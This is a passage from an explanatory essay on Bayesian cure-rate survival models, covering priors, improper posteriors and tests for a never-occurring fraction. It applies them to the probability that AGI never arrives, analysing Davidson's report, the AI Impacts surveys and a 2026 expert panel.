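Here s is the number of susceptible patients among the five who were censored. Wₛ is the sum of 1/(16 + c)⁵ over every way of choosing those s patients, where c is their total observation time and 16 is the total for the five who relapsed. With a beta prior, each value of s from 0 to 5 gives a beta distribution, and the posterior is a weighted average of these six distributions.

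| Records used | Posterior mean of π, Beta(1, 9) | Posterior mean of π, Beta(5, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 50% |
| First two years only | 10% | 49% |
| All ten years | 11% | 43% |
| Invented extension: the five censored patients go 30 years without a relapse | 27% | 50% |

After two years, two patients have relapsed and eight have not. Those eight could be cured or merely slow to relapse, so each posterior for the cured fraction is almost identical to its prior, whether sceptical or hopeful. After ten years, the gap between the two posterior means has narrowed only from 40 percentage points to 32. The records also don't show which prior was better, since they are only 1.2 times as probable under the sceptical prior as under the hopeful one. After 30 years, the five patients who have not relapsed are almost certainly cured. The remaining gap exists because each prior still weighs as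 much as the data, and more patients would shrink it.

When follow-up is short, adding patients would help estimate the never-occurring fraction π only if the latency distribution really is exponential. If its shape is unrestricted, every π from zero up to the height of the survival curve at the end of follow-up fits the data equally well. Within that range, the posterior depends on the priors for π and the latency distribution, however large the sample.

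### Flat priors on regression coefficients

Analysts who want the prior to matter as little as possible often put a flat prior on the regression coefficients, giving every real number the same weight. This prior is improper because its total weight is infinite, and it is usable only if the posterior is proper, with a finite total. Chen, Ibrahim and Sinha (1999), in *A new Bayesian model for survival data with a surviving fraction*, proved that in the mixture model this flat prior gives an improper posterior whatever the prior on the latency.

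As the intercept of the incidence regression grows, the odds of being susceptible grow with it and π goes to zero. Li and colleagues point out that a mixture model with a Weibull latency then becomes an ordinary Weibull regression, so the likelihood levels off instead of falling to zero. For the ten invented patients it levels off only about 15% below its maximum, and an intercept of 50 fits as well as one of 5 million. Under a flat prior, the integral of the likelihood over all intercepts is therefore infinite, and the posterior is improper.

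In the promotion-time model, if we hold the distribution F(t) of promotion times fixed, d events give a likelihood for θ proportional to

θ^d exp(−θ Σ F(tᵢ)),

which goes to zero as θ becomes very small or very large. Its area over log θ is (d − 1)!/(Σ F(tᵢ))^d, which is finite, so a flat prior on log θ causes no trouble.

The theorem needs conditions because F(t) also has to be estimated. Tong (2002), in *Bayesian Analysis and Applications of a Model for Survival Data*, extended the proof from Weibull promotion times to log-logistic, Gompertz and gamma ones. Two of her conditions explain most of the result.

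- The patients who had the event must differ enough in their covariates for the data to determine every coefficient. If no woman relapsed, for example, the coefficient for women could fall without limit at no cost in likelihood.
- The scale parameter of the promotion times needs a proper prior. The prior on their shape may be improper, within limits that depend on the number of events.

Yin and Ibrahim call the posterior "always proper", which leaves these conditions out.

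The condition on the scale matters because the promotion-time model approaches a plain exponential as θ grows and the cells become proportionally slower, so its likelihood also levels off above zero. A proper prior on the scale makes the total finite, but it can determine the answer. Suppose we give the ten patients exponential promotion times, a flat prior on log θ, and a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 10,000 on the log of the cells' rate. Tong uses this variance for the scale parameter. The posterior is proper, and about 98% of it lies at values of π below 1%, although the records are slightly more probable at π = 19%. Nearly half of the normal prior's weight lies on rates so slow that fewer than one cell in ten would grow within ten years, and any of these rates can fit the records if θ is large enough. Almost all the rest lies on rates so fast that every relapse would come almost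 at once, which is inconsistent with the records.

### Vague on one scale, informative on another

Proper priors with a large variance avoid infinite totals but have a similar problem. The package *bayesCureRateModel* (2024) gives each regression coefficient a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 100 by default, and Yin and Ibrahim used a variance of 10,000. For a patient whose covariates are all zero, such priors imply the following prior probabilities for π.

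| Prior | π below 1% | π from 10% to 90% | π above 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on π | 1% | 80% | 1% |
| Log odds of π, variance 100 | 32% | 17% | 32% |
| Log odds of π, variance 10,000 | 48% | 2% | 48% |
| log θ, variance 100 | 44% | 12% | 32% |
| log θ, variance 10,000 | 49% | 1% | 48% |

A wide normal prior on the log odds of π, the cured fraction, amounts to a strong belief that either almost everyone is cured or almost no one is. Relapses in the data rule out the first possibility, so the posterior favors almost no one being cured. For the ten patients' records, the mixture model gives a posterior probability that π is below 1% of 1.3% with a uniform prior on π, 58% with a normal prior of variance 100 on the log odds, and 95% with a variance of 10,000.

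Covariates push even more of the prior probability towards values of π near 0 and 1. If age is recorded in years and its coefficient has a prior variance of 100, the prior standard deviation of log θ for a 47-year-old is at least 470, and the prior probability that π lies between 1% and 99% is about half a percent. Yin and Ibrahim avoided this by standardising age. They also tested sensitivity to the priors on data from the 427 patients in the interferon trial E1690, raising the standard deviation of the coefficients' priors from 100 to 1,000. The estimated coefficient for age moved from 0.236 to 0.235 and the one for treatment from −0.238 to −0.245. They concluded that the model is very robust, but the two priors are nearly identical on the scale of π.

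It is safer to choose a prior by starting from the never-occurring fraction π. In the promotion-time model, where π = exp(−θ), an exponential prior with mean 1 on θ is exactly a uniform prior on π, because P(exp(−θ) < x) = x. *A new latent cure rate marker model for survival data* (2009) sets its priors by specifying a cure rate for each group and a constant c₀, the ratio of θ's prior standard deviation to its prior mean. With a prior cure rate of 20% and c₀ = 0.5, values of θ within one standard deviation of its mean correspond to values of π from 9% to 45%.

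Another way to choose a prior is to plot the survival curves it implies. Yoder, Tredennick and Waterhouse did this in *Gompertz Cure Rate Survival Models with Stan and brms* for a defective Gompertz model of adverse drug reactions, choosing priors that allowed a wide range of curves. The centre of their prior implies that 80% of patients never have the reaction. In 1,000 simulated patients, of whom 40% were not susceptible, the model estimated the non-susceptible fraction at 36.8%, with a 95% credible interval from 21.5% to 50.2%. The data clearly outweighed the prior, but the interval is wide because patients left observation quickly. Under their simulation settings, only about 75 of the 1,000 would still be under observation without a reaction after 30 days.

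### Priors from other patients

If a trial is too short to determine π, data from earlier patients may supply the missing information. Chen and colleagues proposed a prior formed by raising the likelihood of the earlier data to a power a₀ between 0 and 1 and multiplying it by an initial prior. The weight of each earlier patient rises from zero at a₀ = 0 to that of a current patient at a₀ = 1. In the mixture model, this prior and the resulting posterior are again improper if the initial prior on the coefficients is flat.

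Their example was E1684, the interferon trial whose relapse data Li and colleagues analysed. Tong instead modelled deaths, 174 among 284 patients, with age, sex and performance status (how far illness limits a patient's activity) as covariates. With Weibull promotion times and vague priors, the expected number of surviving cancer cells was an estimated 14% lower in women than in men and rose by 0.6% with each year of age, but neither effect was statistically significant. The estimates matched those from maximum likelihood, which Tong takes as evidence that vague priors do not affect the results. But she reports the peak of the posterior, which is always close to the maximum of the likelihood when the prior is nearly flat. The comparison therefore cannot detect posterior weight far from the peak, as with the ten patients.

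Tong then added an earlier melanoma trial, E1673, with 393 deaths among 650 patients.

| Effect on the expected number of cells | E1684 alone | With E1673 at full weight |
|---|---|---|
| Each year of age | +0.6% | +1.0% |
| Women compared with men | −14% | −28% |
| Patients not fully active | −18% | +16% |

The effects of age and sex became statistically significant. The estimated effect of performance status changed sign, although neither estimate differs clearly from zero. With log-logistic promotion times, the 95% interval for the women's coefficient changed from (−0.37, 0.11) to (−0.45, −0.17). Tong does not report cured fractions, so her results do not show how much π changed.

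Estimating a₀ from the data works poorly in this scheme. A beta prior centred on one half led to an estimate of 0.03, and one centred close to 1 led to 0.29. The formula multiplies the prior for a₀ by the earlier likelihood raised to the power a₀. A likelihood over hundreds of patients is a tiny number, which pulls a₀ towards zero, so a low estimate need not mean that the trials disagree. Recording the same survival times in months instead of years would make the likelihood smaller still and lower the estimate.

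Health economists use a more direct method to estimate lifetime survival, which they need to judge whether a new drug is worth its price, often early in a trial. In the "informed" approach, they take π from a cancer registry, an older trial or expert opinion and estimate only the latency from the new trial. In the "uninformed" approach, they also estimate π from the new trial.

For the ten invented patients, the long-term prediction depends heavily on the outside value of π. If we fix π at 10%, the best exponential latency has a mean of 8.9 years, and the predicted relapse-free fraction at 20 years is 19%. If we fix π at 50%, the mean is 4.0 years and the predicted fraction is 50%. The records are only 1.2 times as probable under the first fit as under the second, so the quality of the fit does not reveal a badly chosen π. A registry of patients who received older drugs may well be a poor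 guide to a new drug. A beta prior centred on the registry's estimate is better than a fixed value because the trial data can correct the estimate once follow-up is long enough.

*A Bayesian Hierarchical Mixture Cure Modelling Framework to Utilize Multiple Survival Datasets* jointly models overall and progression-free survival in the melanoma trial CheckMate 067, so that each outcome informs the other, and reports better results than separate models. Sharing information this way is promising because cancers usually progress before they kill, so the progression-free survival curve tends to flatten earlier.

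### Testing for a never-occurring fraction

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so a hypothesis with zero prior probability also has zero posterior probability. An analyst who considers only proper distributions of waiting times gives π > 0 a probability of zero, and no length of follow-up can raise it. If the five censored patients go 30 years without a relapse, the estimated rate in the exponential model only falls to 5/166, or 3% a year. For the same reason, Laplace's rule implies that the event is certain to occur eventually, even after a million trials without it.

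A beta prior on the never-occurring fraction π gives zero probability to π = 0 exactly, so it can never lead to the conclusion that everyone is susceptible. To test whether a never-occurring fraction exists, we have to put some prior probability on π = 0 and spread the rest over positive values. The Bayes factor for a positive fraction is the likelihood averaged over the prior on positive values, divided by the likelihood at zero. Multiplying the prior odds by this factor gives the posterior odds.

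| Prior on π, if it is positive | Bayes factor, ten patients | Bayes factor, with the 30-year extension |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 9) | 1.2 | 8.5 |
| Uniform | 0.8 | 45 |
| Beta(5, 5) | 1.0 | 85 |
| Normal log odds, variance 100 | 0.6 | 8.4 |
| Normal log odds, variance 10,000 | 0.5 | 1.3 |

Starting from even odds that a never-occurring fraction exists, the uniform prior gives a probability of 44% after the actual records and 98% after the extension. With a prior variance of 10,000, the probability is only 56% even after the extension. That prior puts about half its weight near π = 1, where five relapses are practically impossible, and most of the rest near π = 0, where the two hypotheses predict the same data. Very little weight is left for the values that the extended records support.

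These Bayes factors also assume an exponential latency. If susceptible patients differ in risk, some could go 30 years without a relapse, and the evidence for a cured group would be weaker.

One can also compare models by how well they predict observations left out of the fit, which depends less on the width of the prior. Yoder and colleagues did this for their Gompertz model and for exponential, Weibull and lognormal models, none of which allows for a never-occurring fraction. The Gompertz predicted best, about 3.5 standard errors ahead of the lognormal, which came second. The other models predicted too many reactions late in the study. But the score covers only the 120 days of the simulated study, and a proper distribution with a more flexible tail might have predicted those days just as well.

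## From the share of a population to a credence about one event

With enough patients and long enough follow-up, data can correct a poor prior on π. But whether anyone will ever build AGI is a question about one event, so π is a credence instead of a share of a population, and the data set is a single censored record.

### What one record can show

The breast cancer plateau near 60% describes a group of women. Doctors could follow another 286 similar patients and see whether about 60% of them again avoid a metastasis. No such test exists for a forecaster's 20% credence that AGI never arrives, because there is only one case to observe.

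The formulas stay the same. If the event has not happened by time c, the likelihood of that record is

L(π) = π + (1 − π) S_u(c) = S_u(c) + π (1 − S_u(c)).

This rises linearly in π, from S_u(c) at π = 0 to 1 at π = 1, so the best-fitting value is π = 1 whenever the event could have happened by c. A forecaster who relied on the data alone would conclude after one afternoon without the event that it will never happen. If it happened the next day, the likelihood would become (1 − π) f_u(c), and the best-fitting value would jump to π = 0. A single unit can only give an estimate of 0 or 1. The breast cancer estimate is near 60% only because some patients had a metastasis and others did not.

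How strongly the record supports large values of π depends on S_u(c), which cannot be estimated from one censored record either. The forecaster has to get both the prior and the latency distribution from other sources. Under the mixture cure model, the updated odds that the event never happens are then the prior odds divided by S_u(c).

The prior for a single event can be simpler than the prior for a group of patients, because only its mean matters. L(π) is linear in π, so averaging it over any prior with mean μ gives μ + (1 − μ) S_u(c). For example, Beta(1, 9) and Beta(100, 900) both have a mean of 10%, so they always lead to the same credence about a single event. With data on ten patients, they could lead to different conclusions, because Beta(100, 900) carries as much weight as a thousand patients whose cure status is known.

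One could try to turn the credence back into a share by finding a population of similar events. Reviewers of Davidson's 2021 report suggested a class of very hard ancient ambitions, including immortality, teleportation, turning lead cheaply into gold and flying to the Moon. People have achieved only the last of these four. But the other three are censored records too, and a class of ambitions from modern engineering would suggest a much lower share of failures. Choosing the class is the same kind of judgement as choosing the prior.

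### Impossible, prevented or abandoned

AGI might never arrive because no machine can, even in principle, do what the definition requires. It might be possible, but a permanent ban or a catastrophe might prevent it. Or researchers and funders might abandon the attempt even though nobody forbids it.

AGI being impossible corresponds to a patient being cured. If AGI is impossible, it has been so from the start, whether or not anyone knows it. The updating formula therefore applies directly, and each year of serious effort without AGI raises the credence that AGI is impossible.

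Prevention, like the death of a patient in remission, happens at some date, and people can usually see whether it has happened. The years without AGI so far are poor evidence about whether it will happen later. Suppose the hazard is 3% a year for AGI and 0.5% for a permanent ban. The probability that the ban comes first is 0.5/3.5, or 14%, and it is still 14% after fifty years with neither. If the forecaster is unsure of both hazards, those fifty years lower both estimates, and the probability that the ban comes first rises or falls depending on which estimate drops by the larger proportion.

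Abandonment is also visible, but it depends more on how much time has passed, because a long run of failures is a reason to stop. It is the least permanent of the three, since a later generation can resume the work. A forecaster who counts abandonment towards "never" is predicting that nobody will resume it, however cheap computers become.

### Davidson's report as a mixture model

Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since received only yearly reports on the inputs to AI research and on whether AGI exists. He asks what credence this person could reasonably have in 2021 that AGI will exist by a given year. His answers are "reasonable degrees of belief, not objective chances". If AI research were banned or widely abandoned, the reports would show a collapse in the number of researchers. But the person still wouldn't know how hard AGI is to build, or whether it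 is possible at all.

In the simplest version, each calendar year is a trial. Davidson's general form of Laplace's rule starts from the first-trial probability, 1/m, the chance a forecaster in 1956 would have given to the first year. With one virtual success, as he prefers, the chance after k failures is 1/(m + k). The chance of n failures in a row is then

(m − 1)/m × m/(m + 1) × … × (m + n − 2)/(m + n − 1) = (m − 1)/(m − 1 + n).

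This is S_u(n), the latency of the mixture model. Its median is m − 1 years and its mean is infinite.

Davidson describes a physical process that would produce the same probabilities. It draws a yearly chance of success, p, from a beta distribution, runs trials until one succeeds, records which trial that was, and starts again with a new p. He notes that the drawing step has no counterpart in AI research. Forecasters who use the model reason as if p had come from such a draw. The 20% for AGI never arriving is therefore a credence about one event, unlike the 60% of breast cancer patients, which is a share of a population.

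To choose m, he looked at classes of comparable projects, such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build and technologies that transformed work and society. He prefers first-trial probabilities between 1/1,000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as the central value, and thinks anything above 1/50 or below 1/3,000 would be hard to justify. A first-trial probability of 1/300 implies a 25% chance of AGI in the first hundred years of trying. Epoch AI's summary mistakenly gives his best guess for the first-trial probability as 4%, which is actually the probability of AGI by 2036 that follows from 1/300.

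### The weight on impossibility

Because the trials alone make AGI certain in the end, Davidson adds an initial weight on AGI being impossible, which he updates for each year without AGI. With an initial weight of 20% and 64 failed years by the end of 2020, the updated weight is

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × (m − 1)/(m − 1 + 64)).

For m = 300, the chance of 64 failures if AGI is possible is 299/363, or 82%, and the weight on impossibility becomes 0.2/(0.2 + 0.659), or 23%.

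The probability of AGI by 2036 follows from the same latency. If AGI is possible, the chance that it arrives in the 16 years after 2020 is 16/(m + 79). Multiplying this by the updated weight on AGI being possible gives the overall probability. These formulas reproduce his published table to the digit. The second column, which is not in his table, shows what each first-trial probability implied in 1956 about the chance of AGI by 2020, if AGI is possible.

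| First-trial probability | AGI by 2020, if possible | Weight on "impossible" at the end of 2020 | AGI by 2036, no initial weight on "impossible" | AGI by 2036, 20% initial weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 6% | 21% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| 1/300 | 18% | 23% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| 1/200 | 24% | 25% | 5.7% | 4.3% |
| 1/100 | 39% | 29% | 8.9% | 6.3% |
| 1/50 | 57% | 37% | 12% | 7.9% |
| 1/20 | 77% | 52% | 16% | 7.7% |
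| 1/10 | 88% | 67% | 18% | 5.9% |

At Davidson's central value of 1/300, 64 years of failure multiply the odds of impossibility by 363/299, or 1.21. An initial credence of 1% rises to 1.2%, 10% to 12%, and 50% to 55%. The final credence therefore stays close to the initial one, which Davidson says he set by intuition.

Waiting longer changes this slowly, because the odds of impossibility grow linearly. After n failed years, they are the initial odds times (1 + n/(m − 1)). With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and an initial weight of 20%, the odds become even after 897 failed years, in 2853. With an exponential latency that has the same median of 299 years, this would take 598 years. Davidson's latency has a heavier tail, so a very late AGI remains a plausible explanation of the failures for longer.

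His overall estimate combines three definitions of a trial: a calendar year, a 1% increase in total researcher-years, and a 1% increase in computing power. He gives each an initial weight of 30% and assigns the remaining 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. His central estimate is an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. His cautious inputs, with 20% on impossibility, give 1% and 5%, and his aggressive inputs, with 10%, give 18% and 35%.

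The failure probabilities implied by his tables put the updated weight on impossibility at about 13% by the end of 2020 for the central estimate, though the tables do not list this figure. He gives an 80% probability to reaching 2100 without AGI, in which case the weight would rise to about one in six. So in most futures without AGI this century, AGI is possible and comes later, or people stop trying.

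Davidson also raises the weight on "impossible" to allow for the view that AGI needs so many separate achievements that a hundred years of effort has a negligible chance of success. This hardly matters for a forecast to 2036, but someone who reads the 10% as a value of π would be counting some very late arrivals as events that never occur.

Abandonment creates the opposite problem, because the weight leaves it out. Suppose all work on AGI stops for good at the end of 2100. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and the updated 23% probability of impossibility, the probability that AGI never arrives is 86%. Impossibility accounts for 23 percentage points of this and abandonment for the other 63.

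Research that merely stops growing has a similar effect if trials are percentage increases. In one of Davidson's calculations, the number of AI researchers grows by 4.3% a year until 2100 and then stays constant. Even with no weight on impossibility, the probability that AGI takes more than 1.2 million years of effort is 41% with these trials, compared with about 1 in 4,000 if trials are calendar years. Whether π is in practice zero or 41% thus depends on the definition of a trial.

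### When early optimism turns into pessimism

In the last column of the table, the probability of AGI by 2036 rises with the first-trial probability and then falls. A forecaster in 1956 who assumed AGI was possible and gave it a 10% chance in the first year would have given it an 88% chance of arriving by 2020. The 64 years without AGI therefore had a 12% probability if AGI was possible and 100% if it was impossible, which multiplies the odds of impossibility by about 8, from 1:4 to 2:1. The probability that AGI is impossible would have passed 50% in 1983.

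As the first-trial probability rises, the chance of AGI by 2036 if it is possible approaches a ceiling of 20%, the value under Laplace's rule, while the probability that AGI is impossible keeps growing. If that probability starts at 20%, the overall chance of AGI by 2036 cannot exceed 8.2%, which it reaches at a first-trial probability of about 1/33. The same happens with other kinds of trial. Under an aggressive version based on computing power, the probability that AGI is impossible grows from 20% to 50%, which cuts the chance of AGI by 2036 from 22% to 11%.

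Davidson finds these updates implausibly large. He takes them as strong evidence against first-trial probabilities above 1/20 and weak evidence against those between 1/100 and 1/20. This is a fair test of a forecaster's inputs as a set, but it does not show that the first-trial probability is the faulty one. He also argues that the existence of humans proves general intelligence is possible, which suggests a small initial weight on impossibility. Even with a first-trial probability of 1/10, an initial weight of 1% rises to only 8% by 2020.

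The updates are also large because the forecaster considers too few explanations for the failures. If a forecaster is certain that AGI is either easy or impossible, every failure counts towards impossibility. If the 80% on AGI being possible is instead spread evenly over first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000, the failures count mainly against 1/10. Its share of the probability on AGI being possible falls from a third to 7%, and the probability that AGI is impossible rises only to 31% instead of 67%. Time passing without AGI is therefore much stronger evidence against AGI being easy than against it being possible.

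The probability of AGI by 2036 may also fall less than the table suggests. Davidson points out that a forecaster may have chosen the first-trial probability from their estimate of the overall chance of success in the first hundred years. To keep that chance at 25% after putting 20% on impossibility, the forecaster must raise the first-trial probability from 1/300 to about 1/220. The 2036 probability is then 4.0%, almost the same as the 4.2% with no weight on impossibility.

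### The choice of 1956

The count of failures depends on which year is treated as the first trial, and choosing 1956 is a convention. Davidson tries several other starting points. One is around 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable, at a cost of a billion dollars. Another is around 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent rational thought as a system of symbols. A third is 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to automate their work.

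Counting every year since 5000 BC equally makes little sense, because technology advanced far more slowly for most of that time. He therefore also weights each year by technological progress, which he measures by the growth of French income per person. The years before 1956 then add up to 139 trials instead of almost 7,000. In the table, the probabilities of AGI by 2036 are his, and the weights on impossibility come from the formula above, again with a starting weight of 20%.

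| Start of the count | Failed trials by end of 2020 | AGI by 2036, first-trial probability 1/100, no weight on "impossible" | Weight on "impossible", 1/100 | Weight on "impossible", 1/300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 20 | 12% | 23% | 21% |
| 1956 | 64 | 8.9% | 29% | 23% |
| 1650 | 370 | 3.3% | 54% | 36% |
| 5000 BC, weighted by progress | 203 | 5.0% | 43% | 30% |
| 5000 BC, every year equal | 7,020 | 0.2% | 95% | 86% |

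Davidson concludes that the start date makes surprisingly little difference. This is roughly right for the probability of AGI by 2036, if one dismisses the last row as he does. The weight on impossibility is more sensitive to the start date. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, it nearly doubles between a start in 2000 and the weighted count from 5000 BC.

He also shows that an earlier start is equivalent to a lower first-trial probability. A forecaster who begins in 5000 BC with 1/100 and sees 139 failures before 1956 then has the same beliefs about p as one who begins in 1956 with 1/239. The equivalence holds only conditional on AGI being possible, because the first forecaster's weight on impossibility has also risen by 1956, from 20% to 38%. A forecaster who starts the count in 1956 with a weight of 20% therefore assumes either that the earlier centuries are irrelevant or that the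 20% already allows for them.

### Visible progress as missing evidence

The model's most serious limitation is that it records only whether AGI exists each year. A year in which AI systems learned to write most of their developers' code would count as a failure, just like a year in which they learned nothing new. Davidson deliberately designed it this way, to find a starting point that other evidence could then adjust. He leaves out all evidence about the achievements and methods of AI research, estimates of how far the field has come, comparisons with the brain and AI researchers' timelines. He also leaves out claims about physical limits and theorems from computer science, even though they are the most direct evidence there could be on whether AGI is impossible.

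In principle, updating on visible progress only requires multiplying the odds that AGI is impossible by the probability of seeing that progress if AGI is impossible, then dividing by the probability of seeing it if AGI is possible. If the progress is five times as probable when AGI is possible, a 23% probability that AGI is impossible falls to 6%.

The factor of five is hard to choose because it depends on why someone thinks AGI might be impossible. Someone who thinks machines cannot reason at all should be surprised when they solve new mathematical problems. Someone who thinks machines can master any written task but never the judgement needed to run a company would expect the same mathematical progress whether or not AGI is possible, so their factor is close to one. For them, only progress in running companies would count as evidence.

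Davidson considers a related objection, that AGI needs many steps and could not have arrived in the first few years. He responds with a version in which several independent tasks must all succeed. He sets each task's first-trial probability so that the chance of AGI in the first hundred years stays at about 25%. With two tasks the probability of AGI by 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.4%, and with a hundred it rises to 6.9%, because the chance of success moves from the earliest decades to later ones. The weight on impossibility hardly changes, and with two tasks it is still 23%.

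This answers the objection about early years, but the versions agree so closely only because none of them uses information about how many tasks are finished. Davidson shows the effect of such information with tasks that each have a first-trial probability of one half. If one task is still unsolved after 64 years, the probability of AGI by 2036 is 20%. If three are unsolved, it is 0.8%, although the probability by 2120 is still 22%. These figures are the same whether the project began with three tasks or a thousand, because the tasks are assumed to be independent, so solving 997 of them gives no evidence about the last three. Davidson calls this assumption aggressive. In reality, how hard the solved tasks were would be some of the best evidence about the rest.

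### The 2036 figure five years later

When Davidson published the report in 2021, he expected the missing evidence to lower his near-term probabilities, because the best AI systems were still far from AGI. He calculated that ruling out AGI before the end of 2025 on such grounds lowers the central probability of AGI by 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%. Ruling out the same five years barely changes the weight on impossibility, which rises from 23.3% to 23.5% in the calendar-year version with a first-trial probability of 1/300.

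Forecasters who look at AI systems themselves now reach far higher figures. Todd's rough estimates in his article for 80,000 Hours add up to a 70% chance of transformative AI before 2036, compared with Davidson's 4.6%. The definitions differ, but moving from 4.6% to 70% would require the evidence Davidson left out to be about 48 times as probable if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it does not.

A shorter latency also makes future failure stronger evidence that the event is impossible. Suppose two forecasters in 2026 each give 10% to AGI being impossible. The first follows Davidson's calendar-year version with a first-trial probability of 1/300, and the second gives a 70% probability overall to AGI by 2036. If 2036 ends without AGI, the first forecaster's credence in impossibility rises to 10.3%. The second forecaster's rises to 33%, because 10 of the 30 percentage points they had put on no AGI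 by then were for impossibility.

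## The probability of never in published AGI forecasts

Few published AGI forecasts state a probability that AGI will never arrive, like the 10% that those two forecasters gave to AGI being impossible. Most consist of dates, and the way forecasters collect and process the answers determines how they treat the possibility of never. Some forecasters fit a curve that always reaches 100%, which rules out never whatever the respondents believe. Some ask for a date on the condition that AGI arrives. Others set a last date and don't distinguish a very late arrival from no arrival.

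### The AI Impacts surveys

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. The survey described human-level AI in two ways. High-level machine intelligence means that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. Full automation of labour means that for every occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both concern what is feasible, whether or not anyone uses the machines.

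Respondents to the question about tasks had to assume that science continues without major negative disruption. This excludes the unrelated catastrophe that Lewis counts towards never, and perhaps also a permanent ban, depending on what a respondent regards as disruption. The question about occupations had no such condition.

Each respondent gave three points on a curve. Half gave the probability that the event would happen within 10, 20 and 40 years (50 instead of 40 for occupations). The other half gave the number of years until the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three points and averaged the fitted curves. The averaged curve reaches 50% in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

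The gamma distribution described frailties earlier, but here it describes waiting times. Its hazard approaches a positive constant, so the event is certain to happen eventually. The median answers for occupations were 0%, 2% and 10% for the next 10, 20 and 50 years. Someone who gave these answers may well think that machines will never be able to do every job, but any gamma curve fitted to those answers still rises to 100%.

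Respondents asked for a number of years could write "never" instead. Grace and colleagues replaced such answers with 100 million years and report that the exact value made no difference. Few people seem to have used the option. Adamczewski's (2024) later reanalysis, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, gives the average time until a 90% probability as 457,000 years for tasks and 1.01 million years for occupations. If the replaced answers account for nearly all of these averages, about one respondent in 220 wrote "never" for tasks and one in 100 for occupations.

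Respondents who were asked for probabilities could not answer "never". At least 15% of them gave a 0% chance of full automation within fifty years, and they may have meant either "later than 2073" or "never".

AI Impacts ran the latest round of its survey in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, the round had 1,580 respondents, and the 50% date moved to 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts sampled from.

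A 50% date, like the five-year forecast in the example of the ban and the chip shortage, cannot separate timing from the chance of never. For tasks, the wait until the 50% date fell from 24 years in the 2023 round to 18 years in the 2024 round. Suppose the 2023 date came from a mixture model with an exponential latency and a 20% chance of never (π). The mean waiting time, given arrival, would then have been 24.5 years. The 2024 date follows if that mean fell to 18.4 years and π stayed the same, or if the mean stayed at 24.5 years and π fell to 4%.

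### How gamma fits distort the 90% answers

A gamma distribution has two parameters, so it can match two of a respondent's points but usually not all three. Grace and colleagues chose the curve with the smallest squared errors in probability. Under that measure, moving an answer from 90% to 99% carries the same penalty as moving one from 50% to 59%, although the first change cuts the remaining probability from 10% to 1%.

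Adamczewski found that when a gamma curve fits a respondent's answers badly, it tends to match two points closely and miss the third, which is always the 10% or the 90% point. One respondent put the probability at 90% after 150 years. The fitted curve reached 99.98% by then, which cut the chance of "later or never" from one in ten to about one in 5,000. He estimates that the method fits more than 15% of respondents extremely poorly.

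As remedies, he tried switching the error measure to log loss, which penalises mistakes near 0% and 100% more heavily, and using flexible curves that pass through all three points exactly. Both helped with individual respondents, but neither changed the aggregate much. He also tried Weibull and generalised gamma curves, again with little effect.

His own summary differs from the published one mainly for two other reasons. He combines the questions about tasks and occupations, and he takes the median of the respondents' curves instead of their average. The table gives the year by which each version reaches a given probability.

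| Version | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, gamma curves, average | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations, gamma curves, average | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His recalculation gives 2110 for occupations instead of the published 2116. The year 2843 depends heavily on the tails of the gamma curves. No question covered a period longer than 50 years or a probability above 90%, and the 85th percentile of the answers for 90% was only 500 years.

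The choice of curve matters little, which is good evidence about dates within the range of the answers but no evidence about π. None of the alternatives Adamczewski describes has a parameter for the probability that the event never happens, so all the curves he compared assume that it will.

The choice between average and median matters more. Suppose 40% of experts put π at one half and the rest put it at zero. The average of their curves levels off at 80%, but the median curve goes to 100%, so the minority's doubts have no effect on its limit. Similarly, in the survey, most of the fitted curves for occupations are close to certainty by 2500, but a minority with much lower probabilities keeps the average far below that. Adamczewski says he has very low confidence that the median is an improvement.

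### The 2026 expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a two-step survey about AGI that the institute ran in April and May 2026. Its standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong forecasting record) first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. Panelists then gave the year in which they expect this, if it happens.

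The definition requires an AI system that people can buy and that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. A footnote instead describes the system as exceeding top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

The median expert gave 80% for the first step. For the second, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% probability by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. Multiplying the two steps gives the unconditional probabilities:

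- by 2039, 0.8 × 0.25 = 20%
- by 2050, 0.8 × 0.50 = 40%
- by 2065, 0.8 × 0.75 = 60%
- before 2100, 80%.

The year 2050 is therefore a conditional median, although the heading above the result omits the condition. The unconditional median is the year by which 62.5% of the conditional probability has accumulated, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. If the conditional probability is spread evenly between 2050 and 2065, that year is around 2057.

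These products are only approximate, because the median of a product need not equal the product of the medians. For example, two invented panels of three experts could both have a median probability of 80% for AGI before 2100 and a median conditional year of 2050. In this example, experts whose year is 2035, 2050 or 2070 put 80%, 50% or 20% of their conditional probability before 2050, respectively.

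| | Before 2100 | Year, if it happens | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A, first expert | 95% | 2035 | 76% |
| Panel A, second expert | 80% | 2070 | 16% |
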